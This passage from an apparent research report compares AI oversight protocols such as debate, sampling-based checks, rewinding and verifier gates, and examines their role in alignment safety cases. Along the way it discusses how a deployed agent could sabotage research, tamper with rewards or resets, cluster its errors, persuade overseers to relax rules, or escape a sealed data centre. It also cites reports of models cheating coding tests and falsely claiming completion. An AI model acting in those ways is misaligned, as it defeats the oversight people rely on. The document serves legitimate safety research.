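This doesn't work for human judgement, because an oversight protocol has to treat human judgement as a black box, and nobody can rewrite a black box as a formula. For example, a reviewer can say whether paragraph 3 or 5 of a contract is misleading, but can't answer the same question about paragraph −7, which doesn't exist.

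A proof relativises if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same black box. The proof for debate relativises, unlike Shamir's, because the debaters end up with a question that the judge can answer in the ordinary way, and it makes no difference how the judge reaches the answer. UK AISI's alignment team has argued that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, although they treat this as a rule of thumb and would welcome an exception.

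Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no other single-prover method can fill the gap for every computation. For some computations that query a black box giving random answers, the number of queries a checker needs must grow in proportion to the length of the computation, so checking saves almost nothing over running the computation. This remains true if the prover and checker exchange many messages, and even if a cheating prover has limited computing power.

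Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its million passages are. An AI claims that the contract is acceptable, but one passage is bad. A person who reads 1,000 passages at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. In a debate, an opposing AI that knows which passage is bad can point to it, and the person only has to read that one.

### One AI and a random sample

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate relies on two equally able AIs with the right incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. Debate's supporters would reply that they don't assume an honest AI, because training is supposed to reward honesty. That reply depends on the convergence claim, which is one of the hardest parts of the safety case to support.

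Chen and colleagues therefore look for computations to which the impossibility result doesn't apply. They call a computation robust if its result stays the same when up to some share of the black box's answers, ε, are wrong. Their cheapest protocol for robust computations has five steps:

1. The AI carries out the whole computation and records every question that needed human judgement, along with the answer it used.
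2. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. After that, it can't change an entry without the checker noticing.
3. It proves, using a standard cryptographic method, that the claimed result follows from the recorded answers.
4. The checker picks entries at random. The AI reveals them, and a person answers the same questions.
5. The checker accepts the result only if every answer matches.

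Suppose a result depends on a million judgements and would stay the same if up to 1% of them were wrong. If the AI claims a false result, more than 10,000 of its recorded answers must be wrong, so each random check has more than a 1% chance of finding one. The protocol in the paper makes 2/ε checks, where ε is the 1% tolerance, so it makes 200 here. These would miss all the wrong answers at most 13% of the time. With 299 checks, the figure falls below 5%, and the same number would be enough for a billion judgements with the same 1% tolerance.

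The next table shows how the number of checks depends on robustness when the result rests on a million judgements.

| Share of wrong answers the result can survive | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching a false result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| None | 950,000 |

The last row is the contract with one bad passage, where sampling saves almost nothing.

Chen and colleagues also offer a version without cryptography, which works even against a cheating AI with unlimited computing power. It requires more work from the checker's computer, and more human checks if later questions depend on earlier answers.

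Another protocol from Chen and colleagues needs no robustness and makes only one query, but it requires a black box whose answers follow a polynomial of fairly low degree. The AI commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. If any answer is wrong, the second polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point, so a single random query is very likely to expose the error. Someone could put a database into this form by extending it to the extra values that Shamir's method uses. Nobody knows how to do that with a person's judgement, though Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step toward black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

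### Robustness and stability

Robustness resembles the stability that debate needs, but a mistaken assumption of robustness is more dangerous. In prover-estimator debate, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest prover may lose if its argument isn't ρ-stable, but a dishonest prover still does badly, so a developer who wrongly assumes stability gets a less useful system. In the protocol for a single AI, an honest AI can always prove a true result, but a dishonest one can get a false result accepted if the computation isn't robust, which makes the system unsafe.

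For a simple vote, the checker could guard against this by rejecting any claimed result with a narrow margin, much as the challenger does in Li and colleagues' newer debate protocol. Chen and colleagues' general protocol assumes robustness.

The two conditions also measure sensitivity differently. ρ applies to each split of an argument and compounds over the levels, while ε applies to the whole computation at once. If each claim resembles the earlier drug example, where ρ is 4, reversing it means changing a sixth of its subclaims. Over three levels, that is (1/6)³, or one endpoint in 216. With a single AI, a 95% chance of catching a false result would therefore require about 646 random checks. Li and colleagues' protocol needs about 191 debates, each ending in one human judgement. Debate needs fewer judgements because the challenger draws only from the subclaims the defender relies on, and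 at least a quarter of these must be false.

When an argument is stable, the second AI saves some work but isn't essential. It becomes essential when a few errors could decide the result, but then it must be able to locate those errors, which it can't do in an obfuscated argument.

It is unclear how many real questions are robust. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, since people make mistakes anyway and a result that depends on every answer being right wouldn't mean much. They suggest adding robustness by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. But UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, notes that most computations in practice will have at least one unstable point. For example, an AI might first spell out what a vague question means and then gather evidence. If it gets the meaning wrong, all the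 evidence is irrelevant.

One such question among a million is enough to make a computation fragile, and random checks would almost certainly miss it. A person could check the pivotal questions directly if someone knew which they were. UK AISI also lists as an open question whether unstable arguments in ordinary language could be made stable, the way error correction makes unreliable computers reliable.

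### What this could change in a safety case

A single-AI protocol could make a safety case depend less on the convergence claim. Suppose a developer releases only answers that pass 299 checks, and the task can still be done correctly when 1% of its judgements are wrong. Any wrong answer then has less than a 5% chance of being released, whatever happened in training. Exploration hacking would cause more answers to be rejected, making the system less useful but not less safe.

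The guarantee also holds for each question separately, so it still applies if a model chooses where to fail.

However, the 5% is the maximum share of wrong answers that pass, so the share of released answers that are wrong depends on how often the model is wrong. If every right answer passes, up to 4.8% of released answers are wrong when the model is wrong half the time, and up to 49% when it is wrong 95% of the time. Retries also weaken the guarantee, since a model with 20 independent attempts at the same false claim could have a 64% chance of getting it through. Running 1,375 checks per answer solves both problems with fairly little work, by reducing the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a million.

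A developer could also use acceptance as the training reward. With 299 checks, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns less than 0.05 on average, a difference of at least 0.95. By the *g*/*m* formula, a model trained to within 0.01 of the best possible reward would be wrong on about 1% of questions at most. Only one model is learning, so the developer doesn't have to establish a two-player equilibrium.

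These benefits depend on conditions that the tasks in a safety case may not meet. The checker must have a description of the computation, because the AI's proof in step 3 is about that exact computation. For the contract, the description is simply to read every passage and apply a rule to the results. For a question such as why a training run failed, nobody can list the necessary judgements in advance. Chen and colleagues say their model doesn't cover tasks that people don't know how to do, and they leave these as an open problem.

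M, the exhaustive debate, has a short description that covers almost any question. But the AI has to carry out the whole computation to make its record, and M is far too large for any AI to run. Doubly-efficient debate has a similar limit. Prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' protocol avoid this limit by following one path through the argument, with the AI deciding how to split each claim.

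An honest AI also has to know what people will say. In the theorem, the AI can consult the black box for every entry, but if people had to supply a million answers, the protocol would save them no work. In practice, the AI would predict their answers. If 0.1% of its predictions were wrong, it would pass all 299 checks only 74% of the time, and with 1% wrong, only 5%. Allowing a few mismatches would help, but the person would have to make more checks. The theorem also treats human judgement as a fixed function, but people don't always answer the same question the same way.

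Also, passing the checks would show only that the result matches what people's judgements imply. A bias that most people share would affect the AI's record and the checks equally. Chen and colleagues report no experiments, and they leave to future work the question of which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

### Rewinding the AI

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the single-AI approach more efficient by rewinding the AI between questions. The developer saves the AI's exact state, asks it a question, then restores the saved state before asking another, which can't be done with a human witness. The AI answers each question with no memory of the others, so it can't adapt its answers to what the checker has already asked. The AI doesn't hand over its record of the computation, but the checker can treat its replies as entries in a record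 the AI fixed before the questioning. Cross-examination gives a debater a similar advantage over its opponent, but rewinding gives it to the checker without a second AI.

Rewinding replaces the cryptographic fingerprint, and the guarantee holds even against an AI with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues wanted to avoid cryptography partly because AI systems are starting to undermine the assumptions behind it. They cite AI-discovered results against the exponential time hypothesis (a long-standing assumption about how hard certain problems are) and a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that builds on those results.

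The computation must still be robust, and the number of human judgements still grows with 1/ε. The savings are in computing time. The checker reads the description of the computation once, in advance. After that, its work on each result depends mainly on 1/ε and the length of the input and output, and hardly on the size of the computation. The AI's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation.

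Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a judge like the image classifier in the original debate experiment. The computation queried the judge on up to 67 million views of one handwritten digit, each showing six random pixels, and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. The result could tolerate errors in about 30% of the answers.

| Views in the computation | Checks by the verifier (median) | Verifier's time compared with running the computation | AI's time compared with running the computation |
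|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| About 1 million | 76 | 4 times | 65 times |
| About 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

With these checks, a false result had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing. The verifier saved time only above about seven million views, but in this test each of the classifier's answers was a quick table lookup. If each answer came from a person, the number of checks would matter far more than the computing time.

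Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the task was much easier than real oversight. They chose 50 images for which the vote was fairly robust. A checker could also have estimated the majority without any AI, by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol is needed when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the experiment did neither.

Rewinding also has to erase everything the AI could have learned from earlier questions. Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the AI can store information anywhere that the checker doesn't restore. This is a serious restriction for an AI doing research inside a company, because the AI would normally be able to write to files, running programs and perhaps other copies of itself. The developer would have to seal off that environment while questioning the AI or restore all of it each time.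 The resource estimates also leave out saving and restoring, although the protocol has to restore a real model's state before every query.

### Signed answers and self-proving models

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a scheme that needs neither an opponent nor robustness. Whoever supplies a judgement digitally signs it together with the question. The AI collects the signed judgements as it works, then proves that its result follows from them. The AI can't forge a signature, so the checker doesn't need to repeat any of the judgements.

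This works for any computation, including the contract with one bad passage, but it wouldn't save human time. The AI can't replace a signed answer with its own prediction, so a person would have to make and sign all one million judgements. The method suits black boxes that are easy to query, such as a database or another model running on trusted hardware. The checker also has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret.

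For problems that need no human judgement, the older methods with one prover still work. In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced self-proving models, which learn to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed checking program. For example, a model might output 53 as the largest number that divides both 212 and 159. The checker confirms that 53 divides both and that 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so none can be larger than 53.

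In self-proving models, the checking program rejects false answers with high probability on every question, however the model behaves. The model's ability to prove true answers is guaranteed only on average over the kinds of questions it trained on. A badly trained model therefore fails to prove true answers but is still unlikely to fool the checker. Kirchner's theorem about prover-verifier training lacks this protection because its verifier is also trained and is sound only if training reached the equilibrium.

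But a person can't replace the checking program. As Chen and colleagues note, the method covers only computations that already have an interactive proof. In AI research, these could include checking a mathematical lemma or a claim about what a program outputs, but not judging whether an experiment was worth running or whether its results support the conclusion.

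## Keeping the error rate low during deployment

A system with a low error rate at the end of training can still make more errors once deployed. People may ask it new kinds of questions, or it may have behaved well only during training. The third claim in the safety argument is that the error rate stays low during deployment, and the fourth is that the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm. Both depend heavily on where the system works and what it can affect, so Buhl and colleagues describe the deployment in some detail.

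### An agent in a sealed data centre

The company runs two copies of the system. One discusses research ideas with developers but can't run code, and the developers log and monitor its conversations. The other is an agent that does research in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, and it works for a fixed period, for example 12 hours, with unrestricted use of the data centre. Buhl and colleagues expect such a run to replace one to two weeks of human work. The agent sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

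Debate is used in two places:

1. During the run, a debate scores every action, on a question such as whether it is the right next step. After every *k* steps, the developer retrains the model on these scores, with the same reward as in the original training.
2. After the run, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper *n* times. The developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

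A model that imitates human judges decides these debates, so human time doesn't have to grow with the number of actions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which doubly-efficient debate continues after training but without human feedback.

Repeating the debate on a paper helps if the debates fail independently. If one debate misses a false paper half the time, ten independent debates all miss it about once in 1,000 times. But if they miss it because of a bias in the judge, ten debates may be no better than one. Repetition also rejects more sound papers, since one that passes each debate 95% of the time passes all ten only about 60% of the time.

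A paper can also mislead without containing a false statement. Scoring the actions that produced it reduces this risk, though Buhl and colleagues think other methods may be needed.

The design doesn't check how several papers fit together. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which shares three authors with the sketch, gives the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is safe but share a hidden assumption. Even if each paper were correct within its stated uncertainty, a developer who treated them as independent evidence would be overconfident.

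### Low stakes and the regret bound

The design needs a low-stakes setting, an idea from *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021). A setting is low-stakes if any small set of decisions matters little, so people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than retraining takes. When the questions change, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the damage adds up. This requirement rules out any AI that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

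The formal version uses these quantities:

- *T* is the total number of decisions.
- *U* is the expected value of giving a particular output now, if the AI makes every later decision as an aligned system would.
- ρ is the most that any single decision can change *U*. It is unrelated to the ρ that measured stability in debate.
- *k* is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions.

The goal is to limit the system's regret, the amount by which its total value falls short of an aligned system's, to O(ρ*k*√*T*), where O means "up to a constant factor". Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average regret per decision shrinks over time. If ρ is 1, *k* is 100 and the constant is 1, the regret is at most 100,000 after a million decisions (0.1 per decision) and at most a million after 100 million decisions (0.01 per decision).

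That bound assumes a perfect training objective. Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound of O(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*) to allow for an error rate of ε′. The second term grows in proportion to *T*, so its average per decision doesn't shrink. In the example, it overtakes the first term after 4 million decisions if ε′ is 5%, and after 10 billion if ε′ is 0.1%.

The bound gives little assurance about a single run. With 1,000 actions and *k* = 100, the first term is about 3,200, which is more than the 1,000 the agent would lose if every action were as bad as possible. Retraining after every action would reduce the term to about 32, which still allows 32 of the worst possible actions. A safety case therefore needs a separate argument about what can go wrong within one run.

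The mathematics also doesn't fully cover neural networks. The standard proof applies to convex losses, which have a single valley for training to descend into, and neural network losses aren't convex. Christiano expected a similar bound to hold in practice, partly because any satisfactory alignment scheme must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. That is a reason for optimism, but a safety case would need evidence from real systems.

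### How many bad actions are too many?

Buhl and colleagues use *Z* for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, but they don't estimate it. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and sabotaging the research takes ten bad ones. An error rate of 5% allows about 50 bad actions per run, while a rate of 0.1% allows about one.

The second figure looks safe if errors are random. But an average error rate doesn't limit how a model distributes its errors. With a rate of 0.1%, a model could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth.

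| Error rate | Average bad actions per run | Runs with at least ten, if errors are independent | Runs with at least ten, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | Practically all | All |
| 0.1% | 1 | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10 |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | Practically none | 1 in 1,000 |

The sketch proposes to support this part of the argument by calculating the expected number of bad actions, which it calls straightforward. The last column suggests that this is true only if the developer can also show that errors don't cluster. Otherwise, the required error rate is far below what the debate theorems can easily provide. Prover-estimator debate guarantees an error rate below 5ε. With the settings used earlier (ρ = 4 and three rounds), even a 0.1% bound would allow each of the guarantee's first two conditions to fail on only about one question in 1.3 million.

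*Z* can also change. Retraining may make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer actions to do the same damage. Errors could accumulate across runs if the agent interfered with the reset, or if separate copies used the fact that they are the same model to coordinate without communicating. Buhl and colleagues also leave open what counts as an action. If writing an entire program is one action, a single bad action might be enough.

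These calculations cover only sabotage through false research papers. The sketch also mentions malicious code hidden in the results and the agent's escape from the data centre, but doesn't work through either. The copy that talks to developers needs a separate argument because it could manipulate them.

In a forum reply, Marie Buhl, posting as Marie_DB, called the fourth claim the weakest part of the sketch. The deployment rules might fail, for example because the agent persuades people to relax them or interferes with the retraining inside the data centre. Buhl was still fairly optimistic that other controls could handle these problems for a while, leaving debate to catch subtler sabotage.

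### Putting the alternatives in the same data centre

To replace debate in this design, a scheme must score thousands of new actions for which nobody knows the right answer. Scoring them by waiting to see how the research turns out may not be an option. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for UK AISI's alignment team, argues that alignment research may lack tasks where researchers can safely try something, observe the outcome and adjust.

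The table compares what each scheme would need to score one new action.

| Scheme | Model in use | Source of the score | Machine time | Human time | Are labels needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The agent | A debate before a simulated judge | One debate | Keeping the simulated judge accurate | No |
| Iterated amplification | The model trained to answer directly | Agreement with a newly combined answer | Several calls to two models | Keeping the simulated person accurate | No |
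| Recursive reward modelling | The latest agent | A reward model trained on AI-assisted ratings | One call to the reward model, plus helpers for rated actions | Rating a sample of actions | No |
| Prover-verifier training | The helpful prover | The verifier | One call to a much smaller model | None | Yes, to train the verifier |
| Consultancy | The adviser | The judge's confidence after questioning | One conversation | The whole conversation, unless a model judges | No |
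| Market making | The predictor | The person's final opinion after the adversary's arguments | Several rounds with both models | Reading all the arguments | No |

The last column shows only whether a developer could compute the score on new work, and a score that needs no labels can still be wrong.

### Schemes that could keep training

Iterated amplification could continue during deployment with few changes, because the developer can rebuild one level of the tree of sub-questions whenever the model needs a new target. Christiano and colleagues reported 3 to 10 calls per answer, so at that rate a run of 1,000 actions would take 3,000 to 10,000 calls to both the main model and the model that imitates people. People would still have to supply examples for the imitator. The main model's replies to the imitator change as the main model changes, and an outdated imitator may handle them badly.

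Retraining this way keeps the model close to the combined answers, which supports the no-drift claim as long as those answers stay accurate. But imitation suits questions with one right answer better than research, where two different next steps may both be good. For research, a developer might have to turn the combined answers into a reward instead, which has its own risks.

Recursive reward modelling takes the least work to score of the schemes that could keep training during deployment. The reward model can score every action while people rate only a sample. Rating 2% of a run's 1,000 actions at ten minutes each would take people 3 hours and 20 minutes. Leike and colleagues suggest that the agent could help decide when to ask for feedback, for instance when it is very uncertain. That would reduce the work further, but it might miss loopholes where the reward model is confidently wrong.

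Besides collecting new ratings, the developer must protect the process that produces the reward. Leike and colleagues use the term reward tampering for cases where an agent interferes with the feedback, the code or the stored reward. More accurate ratings don't prevent this, so the developer may need more secure software and hardware. The same risk applies to debate or any other scheme that retrains an agent inside a data centre the agent can use freely.

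Training could also continue during deployment under consultancy, but this might raise the error rate, because each update would reward the adviser for whatever convinced the judge. An AI judge would save human time, but the open-consultancy results from Kenton and colleagues suggest that it would not solve the problem.

Replacing free questioning with the small checks described earlier would give a better reward. In the easiest case, five checks were enough to accept a claim, so 1,000 actions would need 5,000 checks. At one minute each, that is 83 hours, or about two working weeks. The review would take as long as the human work the agent was supposed to replace.

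Market making loses its training signal if the developer discards the adversary after training, as *AI safety via market making* proposes. The predictor can still forecast a final opinion with one call, but nobody hears the arguments or forms an opinion to compare with the forecast. To correct drift, a developer would have to keep the adversary and run the full procedure on at least a sample of questions.

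The predictor is also a question-answering system rather than a general agent. It could suggest the agent's next action or judge actions that another model proposes. In the second case, retraining the other model on the predictor's forecasts would reward it for finding actions the predictor wrongly approves.

All of these schemes rely on human judgement, real or simulated, that may become less reliable as the questions change. On the forum version of the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a critic worried that debaters could push simulated judges into unfamiliar situations. Buhl replied that the developer could keep the questions similar to those in training and also retrain the judges. The critic answered that real people can also be confused by a kind of question they have never considered, even during training. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, hoped to find protocols that report uncertainty when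 questions move too far from those people usually judge well. Such a protocol would make fewer mistakes, but it might decline to answer some of the questions people most need help with.

### Schemes that can only reject outputs

Prover-verifier training is better suited to checking outputs than to continued training. The verifier is so much smaller than the prover that checking every action would take very little compute. But retraining the verifier requires labels, which nobody has for new research, and a prover that keeps training against a fixed verifier learns to exploit it, as Kirchner and colleagues found. It is safer to freeze both models and block any action the verifier gives a low score.

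Suppose the prover proposes a bad action 5% of the time, and the gate accepts 10% of bad actions and 95% of good ones. About 0.55% of accepted actions are then bad, roughly a ninefold reduction. The gate rejects about 93 of every 1,000 proposals, and each new attempt is another chance for a bad action to be accepted.

A gate doesn't stop the model from drifting. If the prover's error rate rose to 50%, 9.5% of the actions accepted by the same gate would be bad. The third claim would therefore have to cover the combined system and include evidence that the gate still works on new kinds of actions and that the prover hasn't become much worse. For computations that are robust and fully specified, the single-AI protocols from the previous section could provide a stronger gate.

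Gates help more directly with the fourth claim because they can stop a bad action before it happens. Leike and colleagues point out that blocking can work better than a large penalty, since an agent may accept the penalty if it expects a larger reward later. But people have to know which actions to block, and they may need AI help to work that out.

Debate could also screen individual actions. In the basic sketch, a low score leads to retraining, but the agent may already have acted by then. The third and fourth claims therefore both fail when the stakes are high, because a few errors may be enough to cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues suggest scoring candidate actions before the agent carries one out, and generating many candidates to reduce the risk further. They think this might be enough to repair the third claim but would only partly repair the fourth. UK AISI suggests a related approach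 of averaging over many outputs so that no single response is used directly.

### What AI labs have described

Labs have published work on parts of this design, but none appears to have described retraining a deployed model on scores from debate, AI critics or AI-assisted graders. Google DeepMind's experiment with a critic and DeepSeek's proof checker, both described earlier, used AI criticism during training on mathematics.

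Labs also use AI to evaluate models outside training. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites Petri, an auditing tool Anthropic released in 2025, as an example of AI agents generating test environments. It also cites a survey of research staff, reported in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as a possible informal way to combine evidence about safety. Neither Petri nor the survey provides a reward for continued training.

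The same paper describes online learning as a promising way to maintain performance as conditions change. Its larger concern is whether the training signal is correct, because retraining on a flawed signal would preserve the flaw.

Error rates can also depend heavily on the task. The paper cites 2026 lab reports in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both, and these rates are per task rather than per action. But if a data centre's agent is given the hardest research questions, it could make far more errors than an average over ordinary work would suggest.

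## Why published alignment safety cases rest on debate

Debate leads in published safety cases because of one detailed sketch, which Buhl and colleagues released in May 2025, and the research programme that the UK AI Security Institute built around it. Since then, nobody appears to have published an alignment safety case that uses amplification, recursive reward modelling or another scheme instead. Explaining debate's lead therefore mostly means explaining why four researchers at one institute chose it and why nobody has written a rival version.

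### The published sketches

The UK nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, but most of the work on safety cases for advanced AI has appeared since 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, list 13 examples of this work, some of which are general guides or company policies. The more specific sketches on the list make five kinds of argument:

- Inability: the system isn't capable of the harm in question. Goemans and colleagues (2024) wrote a template of this kind for cyberattacks.
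- Control: restrictions and monitoring would stop the system from doing serious harm even if it tried. Korbak and colleagues (2025) sketched such a case.
- Safeguards against misuse: people can't easily get the system to help them cause harm. Clymer and colleagues (2025) wrote an example.
- Evaluations for scheming: test results support the claim that the system won't cause a disaster by secretly working against its developers. Balesni and colleagues (2024) explored how to build such a case.
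- Alignment: the system could cause serious harm by itself but won't. The debate sketch is the only detailed example.

Anthropic has also published three sketches of safety case components, and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) offers a framework for one type of harm.

Buhl and colleagues describe theirs as the first detailed safety case sketch focused on alignment, and the first whose central evidence is theory about training rather than test results. They also say it is debatable whether their argument counts as alignment, control or a mixture, because it assumes that every remaining error does as much damage as possible. The only example of an alignment case therefore relies partly on containment.

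### Debate's merits, then and now

There are now good reasons to base alignment safety cases on debate. Debate has a proved error bound for players with limited computing power, and the proof treats human judgement as a black box. Nobody has proved a comparable result about training with any of the five alternatives without assuming that the developer already knows the right answers.

Of the alternatives to debate, the single-AI protocols of 2026 come closest to supporting a safety case, but they require robust computations, whose results don't change when a small share of the judgements are wrong. Li and colleagues point out that, for a single step of an argument, this requirement is a special case of the condition their debate protocol needs. If a result doesn't change when 1% of its judgements are wrong, its ρ is at most 100, so debate can handle it too.

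A claim can have a ρ of 1 without being robust. Suppose an AI claims that at least one of 1,000 test runs failed, and names the run. One wrong judgement about that run would overturn the claim, so it isn't robust. But ρ is 1, because a challenger can go straight to the named run. Li and colleagues still call the two approaches incomparable overall, because the single-AI protocol needs a full description of the computation in advance, while debate needs only an agreed rule for combining the answers at each step.

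Very little of this evidence existed when Buhl and colleagues chose debate. In their safety case sketch, they described prover-estimator debate as "forthcoming". The first preprint appeared a month later, and the corrected theorem appeared only in July 2026. In the same month as the sketch, UK AISI wrote that theory predicted debate and other oversight methods would not converge to approximate honesty, because of obfuscated arguments. Experiments were also inconclusive, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that debate had mainly helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked.

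The researchers did have reasons for optimism. There was already a theorem about doubly-efficient debate between players with limited computing power, though it covered a narrower set of problems, and Pfau was describing the new protocol in talks by April 2025. So merit can explain their choice of debate only if they hoped a proof would follow. That hope has been borne out fairly well, but this doesn't show why they placed it in debate rather than another scheme.

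### The people involved

Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, the papers on doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate, and the safety case sketch. He was UK AISI's chief scientist when the institute launched its alignment fund in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

The group writing safety cases for AI is small. Feakins and colleagues list 13 documents, 11 of which have named authors, and Irving is an author of five, including the inability template and the control sketch. Irving also co-invented debate, and was already part of this group when it turned to alignment.

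That probably made debate the easiest scheme for them to write up, but it doesn't mean they favoured it unfairly. Writing a sketch requires knowing the method's weak points, and this one describes them openly. Having an author who knows the method also hasn't been enough to produce safety cases for other schemes. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the original debate paper and the main paper on iterated amplification, and neither appears to have published a safety case for amplification.

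Research on debate no longer depends on Irving, who is not an author of the October 2026 protocol from Li and colleagues. Jonah Brown-Cohen, however, worked on that protocol and both earlier ones.

### The institute's priorities and money

UK AISI initially planned safety case sketches for a variety of methods, without committing to debate. In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), the institute described working with Apollo Research on evaluations based on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and with Redwood Research on control. It mentioned debate alongside amplification and recursive reward modelling, and said it was unclear whether any of them would work for superhuman systems.

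By May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's new alignment team had chosen honesty as its first goal. The team argued that a deceptive system could hide information people need to keep it safe, that honesty is easier to define than most other aspects of alignment, and that an honest system could help with further research without sabotaging it. These reasons would support any scheme that rewards correct answers, but the team used debate as its worked example.

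AISI then asked other researchers to fill the gaps. In its list of open problems in complexity theory, published for its grant programme, the Alignment Project, AISI puts debate first and calls it "among the most promising candidates". The list has ten suggested subproblems for debate and four for prover-verifier games. Recursive reward modelling appears only in a reading suggestion, and amplification, consultancy and market making don't appear.

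UK AISI warned applicants not to treat the amount of detail on a topic as a sign of its importance. It said much of the variation came from what its own teams and collaborators had worked on, and gave the many questions about scalable oversight and debate as an example. This is the most direct evidence that debate is prominent partly because of who was doing the research.

The programme is large for this field. It launched with £15 million, while Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and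 funded 60 projects in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

The grants came after the sketch, so they can't explain the original choice, but they may help explain why debate stayed ahead. But the institute hasn't used the fund to protect debate from competition. Chen and colleagues, who wrote *How to Avoid Debate*, and Guan and colleagues, who made the single-AI approach more efficient, both thank the Alignment Project for its support. The institute's influence through grants may shrink, since applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page.

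### Why the other schemes have no sketch

Researchers developed most of the other schemes for different purposes. The main papers on amplification and recursive reward modelling date from 2018, about six years before safety cases became a common topic in AI. Consultancy was introduced as a baseline for debate, and OpenAI used prover-verifier training to make solutions easier to check. Zhang and colleagues provide a guarantee for a single adviser, but it covers deployment, not training.

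The lack of proofs for these schemes is a weaker reason than it seems for not basing safety cases on them, because the debate sketch also had large gaps. The table shows the evidence Buhl and colleagues proposed for each part of their argument.

| What the developer has to show | Proposed evidence | Specific to debate? |
|---|---|---|
| Models with realistic computing power can reach an equilibrium | A proof | Yes |
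| Training has settled | Rewards have levelled off and outputs look reasonable | No |
| Training can find a global equilibrium in a reasonable time | A result for much simpler games | Partly |
| The models aren't exploration hacking | Exploration guarantees, which nobody knows how to get | No |
| The protocol gives nearly the same answers as M, the exhaustive debate | A proof | Yes |
| M is mostly right | Theoretical arguments and trial debates, with nothing yet for stability | Partly |
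| The error rate stays low during deployment | Continued training | No |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Threat analysis and a calculation | No |

In the "much simpler games", every strategy fits in a table, so a computer can find the equilibrium efficiently. Buhl and colleagues note that their game isn't like this and call the evidence weak.

In 2025, someone could have written a similar sketch for amplification, with HCH, the ideal tree of human consultations, in place of M and a placeholder for a proof that training reproduces HCH. Most of the other rows would have needed only small changes. But nobody seemed close to such a proof, so the sketch would have been less useful than one for debate.

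One reader of UK AISI's agenda didn't expect debate to work out, but thought many of the subproblems would be useful anyway. The reader also noted that the same exercise could start from ordinary human feedback. Someone who appears to be on the team agreed in a reply that some of the resulting ideas should be independent of debate.

Published safety cases rest on debate for more than one reason. Debate was the scheme most likely to yield a theorem, which is a good reason to try it first. But the timing suggests that the sketch exists mainly because an institute that wanted safety cases already employed an expert on debate. The lack of sketches for other schemes is therefore only weak evidence against them, and their lack of proofs is much stronger evidence.

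### How others place these schemes

Other frameworks give debate a smaller role. Clymer and colleagues described in 2024 how safety arguments might change as AI becomes more capable. Developers would first argue that a system can't cause a catastrophe, then that they can control it, and later that it is trustworthy. For even more powerful systems, they might rely on the judgement of trusted AI advisers. The debate sketch belongs to the trustworthiness stage, which could also rest on any other convincing evidence that a capable system won't misbehave.

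Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to safety for artificial general intelligence uses the term "amplified oversight" for methods, including debate, in which AI helps people judge the work of other AI systems. Buhl and colleagues note that Google DeepMind calls their style of reasoning an "incentives" argument because it depends on what training rewards. That label would also fit a case based on recursive reward modelling or prover-verifier training.

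Early company policies didn't commit to a training scheme either. According to UK AISI's 2024 plan, Anthropic's draft rules for a future class of more dangerous models included "affirmative cases" for safety. Google DeepMind's rules called for a safety case tested by a red team, a group that tries to defeat the safety measures.

Developers have mostly published measurements of how their models behave. Feakins and colleagues cite OpenAI and Apollo Research's work on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. In tests, the method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A result like this is easier to get than a theorem and concerns a real model. But it doesn't show that honesty was the model's best strategy in training, and a model that can detect tests may behave differently outside them.

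### The objection from safety engineering

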